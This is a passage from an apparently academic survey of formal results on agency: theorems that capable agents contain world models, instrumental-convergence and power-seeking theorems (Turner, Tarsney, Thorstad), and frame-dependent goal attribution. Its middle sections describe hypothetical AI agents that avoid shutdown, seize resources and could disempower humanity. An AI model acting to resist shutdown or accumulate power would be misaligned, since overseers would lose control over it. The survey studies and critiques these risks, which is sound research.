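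Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it can have only one belief, that the door and its surroundings are somewhere in R. That belief never changes, so there is little point in attributing it to the doorstop. The same is true of a bottle cap. The thermostat's belief changes with its state but can take only two values. At the other extreme, a detective eliminates suspects one by one, and the detective's model should reflect what the detective has learned about the case. Virgo and colleagues suggest that these systems differ in how closely their states are intertwined with their environments, but they don't offer a measure of this. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designing a regulator must begin with building a model, since the theorem guarantees a model even for a doorstop.

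## Whether capable agents must contain a world model

Since 2024, researchers have also proved results about capable agents, meaning those that can pursue many different goals, or the same goal in many altered environments. The debate behind these results goes back to at least 1991, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any explicit representation of the world. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues argue that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

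### Goals of increasing depth

The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees the true state.

A simple goal is to bring about certain states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, which the agent must complete in order, and into alternatives, of which it must complete one. The *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. For example, a goal has depth 6 if it requires a maintenance robot either to carry out six repair steps in order or to find an engineer and report the fault.

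The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and the history so far as input. Its *regret* is how far it falls short of the best policy. Richens and colleagues limit regret by assuming that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. They assume nothing else about the agent, such as that it satisfies the axioms of expected utility.

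Let P be the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The theorem is that, for n > 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as a term proportional to δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

If P is 0.7 and the agent is perfect, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05 at depth 169. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy, the same guarantee requires a depth of 1,681. So even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information about its environment if it maintains that relative success rate on very long goals. But if P is 0.001, the error at depth 169 could be more than three times P, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about rare events.

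### Extracting the model

To see how the proof works, suppose a mouse can press a lever that gives it cheese with probability 0.7. An experimenter sets it the goal of doing one of two things:

- turn left, then press the lever ten times and get cheese at most k times
- turn right, then press the lever ten times and get cheese more than k times

The turn shows only which alternative the mouse has chosen. Since the mouse can always return to the lever, its chance of success afterwards depends only on the lever.

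| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Perfect mouse turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The mouse starts turning left at k = 7, and dividing 7 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.7. Richens and colleagues use this estimate to prove the bound above, although their printed algorithm first subtracts a half from k, which gives 0.65. Ten tries can't give a much more precise estimate, because a perfect mouse would switch at k = 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

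A mouse with δ = 0.5 must turn right at k = 5. It could turn either way at k = 6 or k = 7, because the less likely alternative is still more than half as likely as the other. Its switch could therefore come at 6, 7 or 8.

Each try adds two steps to the goal (pressing the lever and getting the right result), so ten tries and the initial turn make a goal of depth 21. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole model. The proof therefore requires the agent to be competent only at these test goals, and each transition needs about as many of them as there are tries.

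These goals are bets, and an agent that bets well on everything must have information about the odds. This makes the theorem less surprising than its title suggests. But it avoids the main weakness of the good regulator theorem, which allowed a regulator to count as a model even if it responded the same way to everything. A mouse that always turned left would almost never succeed at these goals when k is small.

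### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The bound is of no use at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method can do better if the agent pursues only the next step's outcome. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. If two levers give cheese equally often, either choice is optimal, whether they give it 10 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. The agent's choices therefore put no limits on either lever's probability. The choices can still show that one lever is at least as good as another, so even this agent's policy may contain some information about its environment.

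### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
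|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals at every level of experience, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the more experienced agents. As agents became able to handle deeper goals with low average regret, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

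However, the agents were explicitly model-based. Each built a model from its experience and planned with it, though the extraction procedure used only its choices. The experiment shows that the procedure works, but not that an agent designed without a model would acquire one. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, deeper goals hardly reduced the error, probably because the procedure was accurately recovering an inaccurate model. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model's probabilities, whether or not they are correct.

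### Randomness and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise. These agents need a failure rate below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn always has at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. For N tries, the new bound is

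|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With ten tries at the lever and δ = 0, this bound allows an error of up to about 0.32, compared with 0.14 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Both bounds go to zero as the number of tries grows.

Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. Such an agent can never find out where it is, but it can still achieve its goals because they have no time limit. For example, a mouse wandering at random in complete darkness will eventually press the lever as often as it needs to, though it may not realise it has achieved the goal. It needs knowledge only for the first turn, when it has to decide which alternative is more likely.

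This extension depends on stating the goals in terms of true states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be optimal while knowing nothing about its world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

Another theorem, for agents that don't randomise, uses much simpler goals. The original goals list every acceptable order of results, which for ten tries means 1,024 sequences. Cifuentes needs only two sequences per goal, such as "get cheese three times in a row" and "get no cheese once". With the 0.7 lever, a perfect mouse prefers three cheeses in a row (probability 0.34) to one miss (0.30), but prefers one miss to four cheeses in a row (0.24). Those two choices show that the lever's probability is between 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the switch at k = 7 gave.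 For a fixed failure rate below ½, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

### Average performance and memory

Few real agents could meet a bound on every goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent's average regret over the test goals is low, and allows the agent to randomise. This covers agents like those in the experiment, which failed at some goals but did well overall. The weaker assumption also weakens the result, because the bound on the average error now includes a term at least as large as the average regret, however deep the goals are. For example, an agent could fail at every goal involving one particular lever and still have a good average.

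When the agent can't see the true state, Nayebi asks it to bet on what it would observe after a given sequence of actions. A bet at even odds shows only whether the agent's probability should be above or below ½, so environments with different probabilities can have all the same best bets. Comparing each event with lotteries of known probability solves this. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of r, the average squared error is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For an agent with zero regret, ten lotteries therefore keep the typical error to at most 0.05.

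There is also a result about memory. Suppose a mouse smells one of two equally common scents, which then fades. After one scent the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and after the other with probability 0.1. If the mouse's memory doesn't distinguish the scents, it will find the cheese half the time on average, whatever it does. A mouse that remembered would succeed 90 per cent of the time, so forgetting costs

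1 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.44

of the best possible performance. Any mouse with lower average regret must remember which scent it smelled. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem led to a similar conclusion, but it required optimal decisions, whereas this result applies to imperfect ones. It doesn't require the mouse to remember anything that its tasks never test.

### Agents that cope with altered environments

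An agent can also be general by pursuing one goal under many conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose single decision, such as a diagnosis, doesn't affect the environment. An experimenter changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, but doesn't let it retrain.

For example, suppose the cheese has always been on the lit side of a box. The lamp might trigger a dispenser that drops the cheese, or the weight of the cheese might switch on the lamp. A mouse that goes towards the light does equally well in both cases. If the experimenter sets the lamp by hand, the mouse should follow it in the first case and ignore it in the second. A mouse that gets this right in both cases must have information about what causes what.

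Mixing changes at random reveals probabilities as well. Suppose the cheese is normally on the right with probability 0.7, and the experimenter moves it to the left with probability q. The best choice changes from right to left when

0.7 × (1 − q) = 0.5

which is at q ≈ 0.29. An observer who sees the mouse switch there can calculate the 0.7.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, an agent's optimal decisions under every mixture of changes to the environment's variables determine the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average. If the decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the recovered graph may miss some weak causal links, and the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, called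 regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. But the theorem applies only to a doctor who can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those nobody can observe, and no real doctor could. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer changes would still require some causal knowledge, though less.

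Adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment by knowing how each action changes the state, even if it doesn't know whether the lamp causes the cheese or the reverse when both change in the same step. Nayebi proves that even complete knowledge of what actions do leaves some causal questions open. Suppose two levers each give cheese half the time, and a hidden coin flip makes them either always agree or always disagree. Each lever has the same probability of giving cheese in both cases, but a mouse that got cheese from the left lever would also have got it from the right lever only if the levers always agree.

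### The lookup table

All these theorems concern information. An observer may be able to recover a model from a system's policy even if the system doesn't use that model when it acts, and Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that agents use the model to plan.

An agent could pass every test by reading its moves from a *lookup table*. The experiment's world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. With ten values of k for each, a table of 20,000 entries could list the best first move for every test goal. About 400 more entries would list the moves for getting from any state to any other. The procedure would recover an accurate model from this agent, yet nothing in the agent would predict the result of an action. Whoever compiled the table might have calculated the entries from the probabilities or found by trial and error which moves succeed.

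Nayebi credits John Wentworth with the idea of a *selection theorem*, which derives facts about a system's internal structure from its good performance. Wentworth and Alex Altair have both pursued the stronger idea that a system that behaves like an agent across many settings must also be built like one, with a model of the world and a process that uses the model to choose actions. Proving or refuting this is called the *agent structure problem*. The lookup table is the standard counterexample to the simplest version, since it behaves exactly like an agent that plans.

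An obvious fix is to limit the system's size. Even a world with two states and two actions allows at least 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) goals of depth 2. That is too many to store a separate entry for each, so a system that handled them all would have to work out its moves somehow. But the limit has to apply to the program the system actually runs, because measures based on the shortest possible description of a policy, such as Kosoy's, give the table and the planner the same score when their policies are identical. The limit would also have to be quite strict to exclude the table of 20,400 entries, which covers all the goals the theorems need. Even then, it wouldn't show that a compact program must keep its model separate from its goal. None of the theorems above supplies the proof that Altair asks for in *My research agenda in agent foundations*.

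The theorems are compatible with Brooks's claim that intelligent machines do not need explicit representations, since an agent could satisfy every theorem here without having any. But some designers hoped that *model-free* training, which teaches an agent which actions work without teaching it to predict their effects, would avoid the difficulty of learning how the world behaves. The theorems imply that training must supply that information anyway if the agent has to achieve long and varied goals reliably. Richens and colleagues conclude that where the environment is too complicated to learn, nobody can guarantee that an agent will achieve such goals without further learning as it acts.

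Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. A fixed table of moves would have no such representation to alter. However, the network only predicted legal moves and did not play to win, so the experiment found a system that used a model but did not pursue a goal.

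## Whether most goals favour gaining power

The theorems about world models concern what an agent must know to achieve many goals. Related work tries to predict what an agent will seek when nobody knows its goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to survive, to keep their present goals and to acquire resources.

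*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An agent values a *final* goal for its own sake and pursues an *instrumental* goal as a means. The thesis is that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent that wants something to happen next year can usually do more to bring it about if the agent still exists then and still wants it. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" wrongly suggests an urge, since hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return even though doing so helps most people achieve their goals.

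He also allows exceptions. Software that can copy itself may not aim to preserve any particular copy, and an agent may change its own final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

Bostrom's other claim, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This lets him set aside the objection that a fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and act on them, because an agent could plan superbly without being able to recognise moral truths. The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

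The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. It might still be possible to predict an agent's goals from what its designers wanted or, if it was copied from a human brain, from that brain.

### Taking resources from a region of no interest

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early formal model that divides the universe into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final state of each region, and it can move resources between regions. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility.

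Suppose an agent wants paperclips in region A and is indifferent to region B. It has 10 units of energy, each enough to make one paperclip. If it first spends 2 units on solar panels in region B, which later return those 2 units and 5 more, it can make 15 paperclips instead of 10. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this, which needs resources but eventually returns at least as many as it uses, a *cheap lunch*. They prove that adding a cheap lunch in a region of indifference never lowers the agent's utility, as long as it uses only resources that the agent's other plans leave spare. It raises the agent's utility if the extra resources make a better plan possible elsewhere.

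Region B may not be safe even if the agent cares about it. If the agent valued leaving B untouched as much as 3 paperclips, it would still build the panels to gain 5. Mark Waser expected intelligent systems to become ethical because cooperation and trade are also useful for many goals, but the agent in this model trades only while trading serves its goals better than taking the resources by force.

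### Power as average attainable value

The best-known theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They take a Markov decision process without its rewards and consider many reward functions R that one could add to it. For each of these, V\*(s) is the total reward that the best policy can expect from state s onwards, where a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. The power of s is then

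POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where the average is over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does, and the factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets whatever reward is there. A junction that leads to two dead ends has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. With three dead ends, it is 3/4.

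The smallest interesting case has three end states. If a mouse goes left, it enters a room and stays there forever. If it goes right, it comes to a junction and can choose either of two rooms, where it then stays forever. The rooms' rewards come independently from the same continuous distribution, and the mouse doesn't discount, so only its final room matters. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of the three are on the right, so

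P(going right is best) = 2/3

If the room on the left represents being shut down, two-thirds of these randomly chosen goals favour avoiding shutdown. Two-thirds of them also favour avoiding any particular room on the right, but the mouse can do that without going left.

Discounting weakens the effect, because the reward at the junction then matters too. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that going right is best is 1/2 + γ/6. This is 1/2 for a mouse that cares only about the next step and approaches 2/3 as the mouse becomes more patient.

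### The main theorem

The result in the example depends on choosing rewards at random. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every initial function, at least as many shuffles favour that action as favour the alternative. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in the three rooms, four of the six shuffles favour going right and two favour going left.

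The theorem compares the long-run patterns of behaviour that two choices make available, such as staying in one room or going round a loop. It assumes a finite world in which the agent sees the true state and maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. There are two further conditions:

- *Symmetry.* By swapping pairs of states, one can turn every pattern available on the left into a pattern available on the right.
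- *Separation.* These patterns share no states with any other pattern that could be the best for some reward function.

Ending up on the right is then optimal for most reward functions. If the right also has an extra pattern that is best for some reward function, the same claim is false for the left, which rules out a tie. In the three-room world, swapping the left room with either room on the right satisfies the symmetry condition, and the other room on the right is the extra pattern.

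Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual score. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while going right keeps thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, which avoids immediate death. They don't necessarily favour surviving as long as possible, since some of those futures may still end in a later death.

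It is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one step leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the step to the state with more power is optimal only a third of the time. Such numbers arise if a mouse can either go directly to a corridor with two end rooms or first enter another room, where it can stay or go on to the corridor. Entering that room gives the mouse three places to end up instead of two, but it is a detour unless that room is the best of the three.

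The definition also counts abilities that agents can't use. Some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, so by this measure anyone who can fill in a ticket has the power to win, even without knowing the numbers. Turner and colleagues suggest a version that counts only the best policies the agent knows, so an agent can also gain power by learning.

### Empowerment

An older measure of power, *empowerment*, is the most information that an agent's actions could convey to its own observations n steps later. It doesn't require a distribution of rewards. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. In the three-room world, the mouse has 0 bits of empowerment in the left room and 1 bit at the junction, because there it can choose which of two rooms it will see.

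The measures can diverge when actions are unreliable. Suppose the junction is icy, so that the mouse reaches the room it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips into the other one. Its power falls from 2/3 to 0.58, which is halfway to the 1/2 of a dead end. Its empowerment falls much further, to

1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

A mouse that slips a quarter of the time can still improve its average reward, but someone using its movements to send messages would convey little information.

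Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of n. If a mouse can enter either of two rooms but has to return to the middle afterwards, its empowerment in the middle is 1 bit when n is odd and 0 when n is even. Empowerment can also leave out control over what happens along the way. For example, a mouse might pass two feeding stations, each with a dish on the left and a dish on the right. In one maze its first choice also fixes the second, while in another it chooses again at the second station. At either station the mouse can reach two places, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both mazes, although the second maze allows twice as many combinations of dishes. Measuring information about the whole route would fix this, giving 1 bit for the first maze and 2 for the second.

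### Decision procedures that one can retarget

Trained systems are unlikely to be exactly optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. It applies to any procedure that takes an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B in n ways if, for every setting that makes it favour A, there are n ways to rearrange the setting so that it favours B, and no two of these rearrangements ever give the same setting. This condition is related to Flint's retargetability but adds a way of counting settings.

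By the theorem, at least n times as many rearrangements of any setting favour B as favour A. The proof matches each rearrangement that favours A with n that favour B, none of which is matched twice. In the three-room world, one can swap the left room's utility with that of either room on the right, so n = 2 and the ratio is at least two to one.

The procedure needn't be rational. Turner and Tadepalli describe one that has no utility function and can be set to any number from 1 to 6. It chooses death only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings lead to survival. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

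In another example, a player of the video game Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. For a procedure that picks the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other moves as favour moving down. This doesn't show that moving down gives up power, because the count would be the same for any one move compared with the other four. A result about power also requires showing that the larger set of outcomes is available only to an agent that stays alive or gains some other advantage.

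Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a reward function may be a poor description of a trained agent's goals. Rewards change a network during training, but the network may not pursue reward in new situations. They therefore treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. They speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to retarget and will eventually produce agents that take power from people.

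### The distribution of goals

Designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards, and Turner and colleagues accept that some shuffles are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose designers make the left room the best one 95 per cent of the time, and the rewards are otherwise random. The best policy then goes right with probability 0.05 × 2/3, or about 3 per cent. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover the 95 per cent of cases in which designers succeed. Turner and colleagues reply that designers may find it hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but this is a claim about engineering and not part of the proof.

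The result also depends on which outcomes the possible goals distinguish. Suppose a robot can shut down at any of three docking stations and still has two end states in which it keeps running. If each of the five end states gets its own random reward, the best policy shuts down three times in five. If the three stations always have the same reward, they count as one end state, and the best policy shuts down one time in three.

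In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to assume as little as possible about an agent's goals. The agent faces a decision tree with finitely many choices and chance events, and its utility depends only on the final outcome. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that is symmetric across outcomes, excludes no range of utilities, and almost never makes every outcome equally good. Tarsney intends the distribution to represent ignorance of the agent's goals, and doesn't claim that real AI systems get their goals this way.

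In this framework, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can choose from. Having a wider range could mean several things.

| How the wider range relates to the narrower one | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It contains the narrower range and more | Chooses it more often than not |
| It extends beyond the narrower range in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| It contains the narrower range and more, after relabelling the outcomes | Chooses it at least half the time |
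| It extends beyond the narrower range in every direction, after relabelling | Chooses it more often than not |

For example, suppose an agent can either accept a crumb or go where it can choose between a crumb and cheese. If it prefers cheese, which happens half the time, it takes the second option. If it prefers the crumb, the two options are equally good and it picks one at random. It therefore takes the second option with probability 3/4.

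The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that some instrumental goals are convergent, but doubts that power is one of them. He warns that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, nobody could be worse off for having it. Tarsney admits that his results are elementary but thinks they still have content. An agent may accept some risk to gain a wider range of options. Survival and free information both widen that range, since a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing and an informed one can ignore what it has learned.

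But one range seldom contains the other, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are three outcomes. With one kind of power, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. With another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

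| Agent's utilities for the three outcomes | Ruling one out | Making one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the worst outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the best one. We can't say which power a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

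### Keeping options open and taking control

The theorems about rewards usually involve a single agent, so power in them doesn't mean power over others. Turner and colleagues' results suggest that an optimal robot will tend not to break a vase straight away, because it couldn't undo the damage. This is power-seeking in the same formal sense as avoiding shutdown, but most people would call it caution. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from anyone else.

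Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would agree to whatever toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't defer to each other.

The incompleteness of the ranking matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would prefer having such power to most other situations, but it might still not try to gain it. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1, a failed attempt has utility 0, and the agent expects utility x if it leaves things as they are. It should try only if its chance of success is greater than x. An agent that expects 0.9 needs better than a 90 per cent chance, while one that expects 0.1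 needs only slightly more than 10 per cent. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about an AI system with a good chance of absolute power than about one living among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things it wants.

### From incentive to behaviour

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three increasingly strong claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that many would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity needs the third claim, which he argues neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish. He says, as an example, that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

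The bank example doesn't contradict any theorem, because a utility function can include fairness and the welfare of others. It describes an agent whose goals belong to the minority that disfavour robbery. A prediction therefore depends on how common such agents are, which the theorems don't establish. Tarsney observes that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it for its own sake. Developers who train a system to respect other people's control are trying to make goals that disfavour taking power more likely.

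Thorstad doubts that training will fail badly enough to cause catastrophe. He accepts that it can go wrong, as when an agent rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But misalignment can be as minor as slightly overvaluing green tea, and catastrophe requires much more. The agent would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern. Thorstad thinks this is less likely for language models, which understand human values better than simple game-playing agents do. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons.

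The model's answer shows that it can recognise the right thing to say, but is weaker evidence of what it would do. The same problem affects Thorstad's example of an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He thinks a system trained on vast amounts of text is unlikely to make this mistake, and points out that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake. But the language model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes sometimes collected a key that was no use to it.

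## Whether goals belong to the system or to its description

Predicting a system's behavior from its goals assumes that it has goals, and the theories differ on which systems do. The table shows how each theory classifies the five test systems and the main choice someone has to make before reaching each classification.

| Definition | Ball | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Mouse | Chess program | Choice it needs |
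|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues: steers by feedback | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether the energy supply is inside the boundary |
| Nagel: plastic and persistent, with independent variables | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | How the system divides into parts |
| Flint: moves from a large basin to a small target | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The target and the variables that count |
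| Orseau and colleagues: a goal predicts better than a rule | No | No | Borderline | Yes | Yes | The class of goals and the prior |
| MacDermott and colleagues: a goal predicts better than chance | Depends | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which variables are decisions and utilities |
| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt if its actions had other effects | No | No | No | If it learns | If it can learn new rules | The variables, and how much history to include |
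| Friston: stays distinct from its surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Where the Markov blanket lies |
| Trim: makes preferred outcomes likelier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The boundary and the preferences |
| Maximises some utility over whole histories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, because any goal is allowed |

All the definitions classify a mouse that learns as goal-directed. They disagree most about the ball, which four classify as goal-directed and four do not. Under the remaining definition, from MacDermott and colleagues, the answer depends on how the modeller describes the ball. If the modeller treats the direction in which it rolls as a decision and low ground as its utility, the ball always takes the best action and gets the maximum score. Every definition requires the modeller to make some choice, except the trivial one that classifies everything as goal-directed.

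The choices in the last column make up a *frame*. If the verdict changes with the frame, it is unclear whether a goal is part of the system or part of somebody's description of it.

### Four properties and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. They start from an existing definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on the choice of frame.

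The boundary between a system and its surroundings can be drawn in more than one place. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and the program's optimal policy can differ depending on that choice.

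A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, whereas a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Kenton and colleagues' test comes close to making this distinction precise, but they acknowledge that its result depends on which variables the model includes.

One can attribute goals even to objects that don't seem to have any. One could say that a broken thermostat whose output is always 20°C wants 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

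Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count as adaptation. A policy that always turns left at a red light and right at a green one is adaptive if responding to input is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. The argument doesn't imply that every system is an agent in some reasonable frame. An agent needs all four properties, so if every reasonable standard of adaptation excludes the bottle cap, redrawing the cap's boundary won't make it an agent. They call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that someone has to make them, not whether some are better than others.

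### One robot, two sets of beliefs

Researchers have also tried to define when a description in terms of beliefs and goals fits a physical system. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider a machine whose internal state changes in response to inputs. An interpretation pairs each internal state with a belief, which is a probability distribution over a hidden variable, and includes a model of how that variable produces the inputs. The interpretation is *consistent* if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief paired with the new state is the one Bayes' rule gives.

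*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds actions and rewards. For the interpretation to hold, the machine must also take the optimal action given the belief and goal attributed to it. The machine never observes the reward, which exists only in the interpretation.

These definitions are easy to apply to a toy robot with two internal states, "left" and "right". At each step, a light flashes on one side, the robot's state changes to match, and the robot drives to that side. Suppose an observer assumes that a piece of cheese moves to a random side before each flash. The observer can then interpret the robot in the following two ways.

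| | Cheese-seeker | Cheese-avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that the cheese is by the flash | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of reaching the cheese | +1 | −1 |
| Value of missing the cheese | −1 | +1 |
| Expected value of driving to the flash | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 |
| Expected value of driving the other way | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Both interpretations are consistent. Before the flash, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so Bayes' rule gives the beliefs in the table afterwards, and driving to the flash is optimal in both columns. Yet the interpretations contradict each other about where the robot thinks the cheese is and whether the robot wants it. No sequence of flashes can distinguish them, because they predict the same movement every time.

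The robot's workings still rule out many other interpretations. A robot that believed the cheese was by the flash with probability 0.9 and wanted to avoid the cheese would drive the other way. The robot also can't believe that the cheese stays in one place and that each flash is 90 per cent reliable. Under that belief, Bayes' rule would give a probability of 0.9 that the cheese is on the right after a single flash on the right, but 0.5 after a flash on the left followed by one on the right. The robot is in the state "right" in both cases, and one state can't represent both probabilities.

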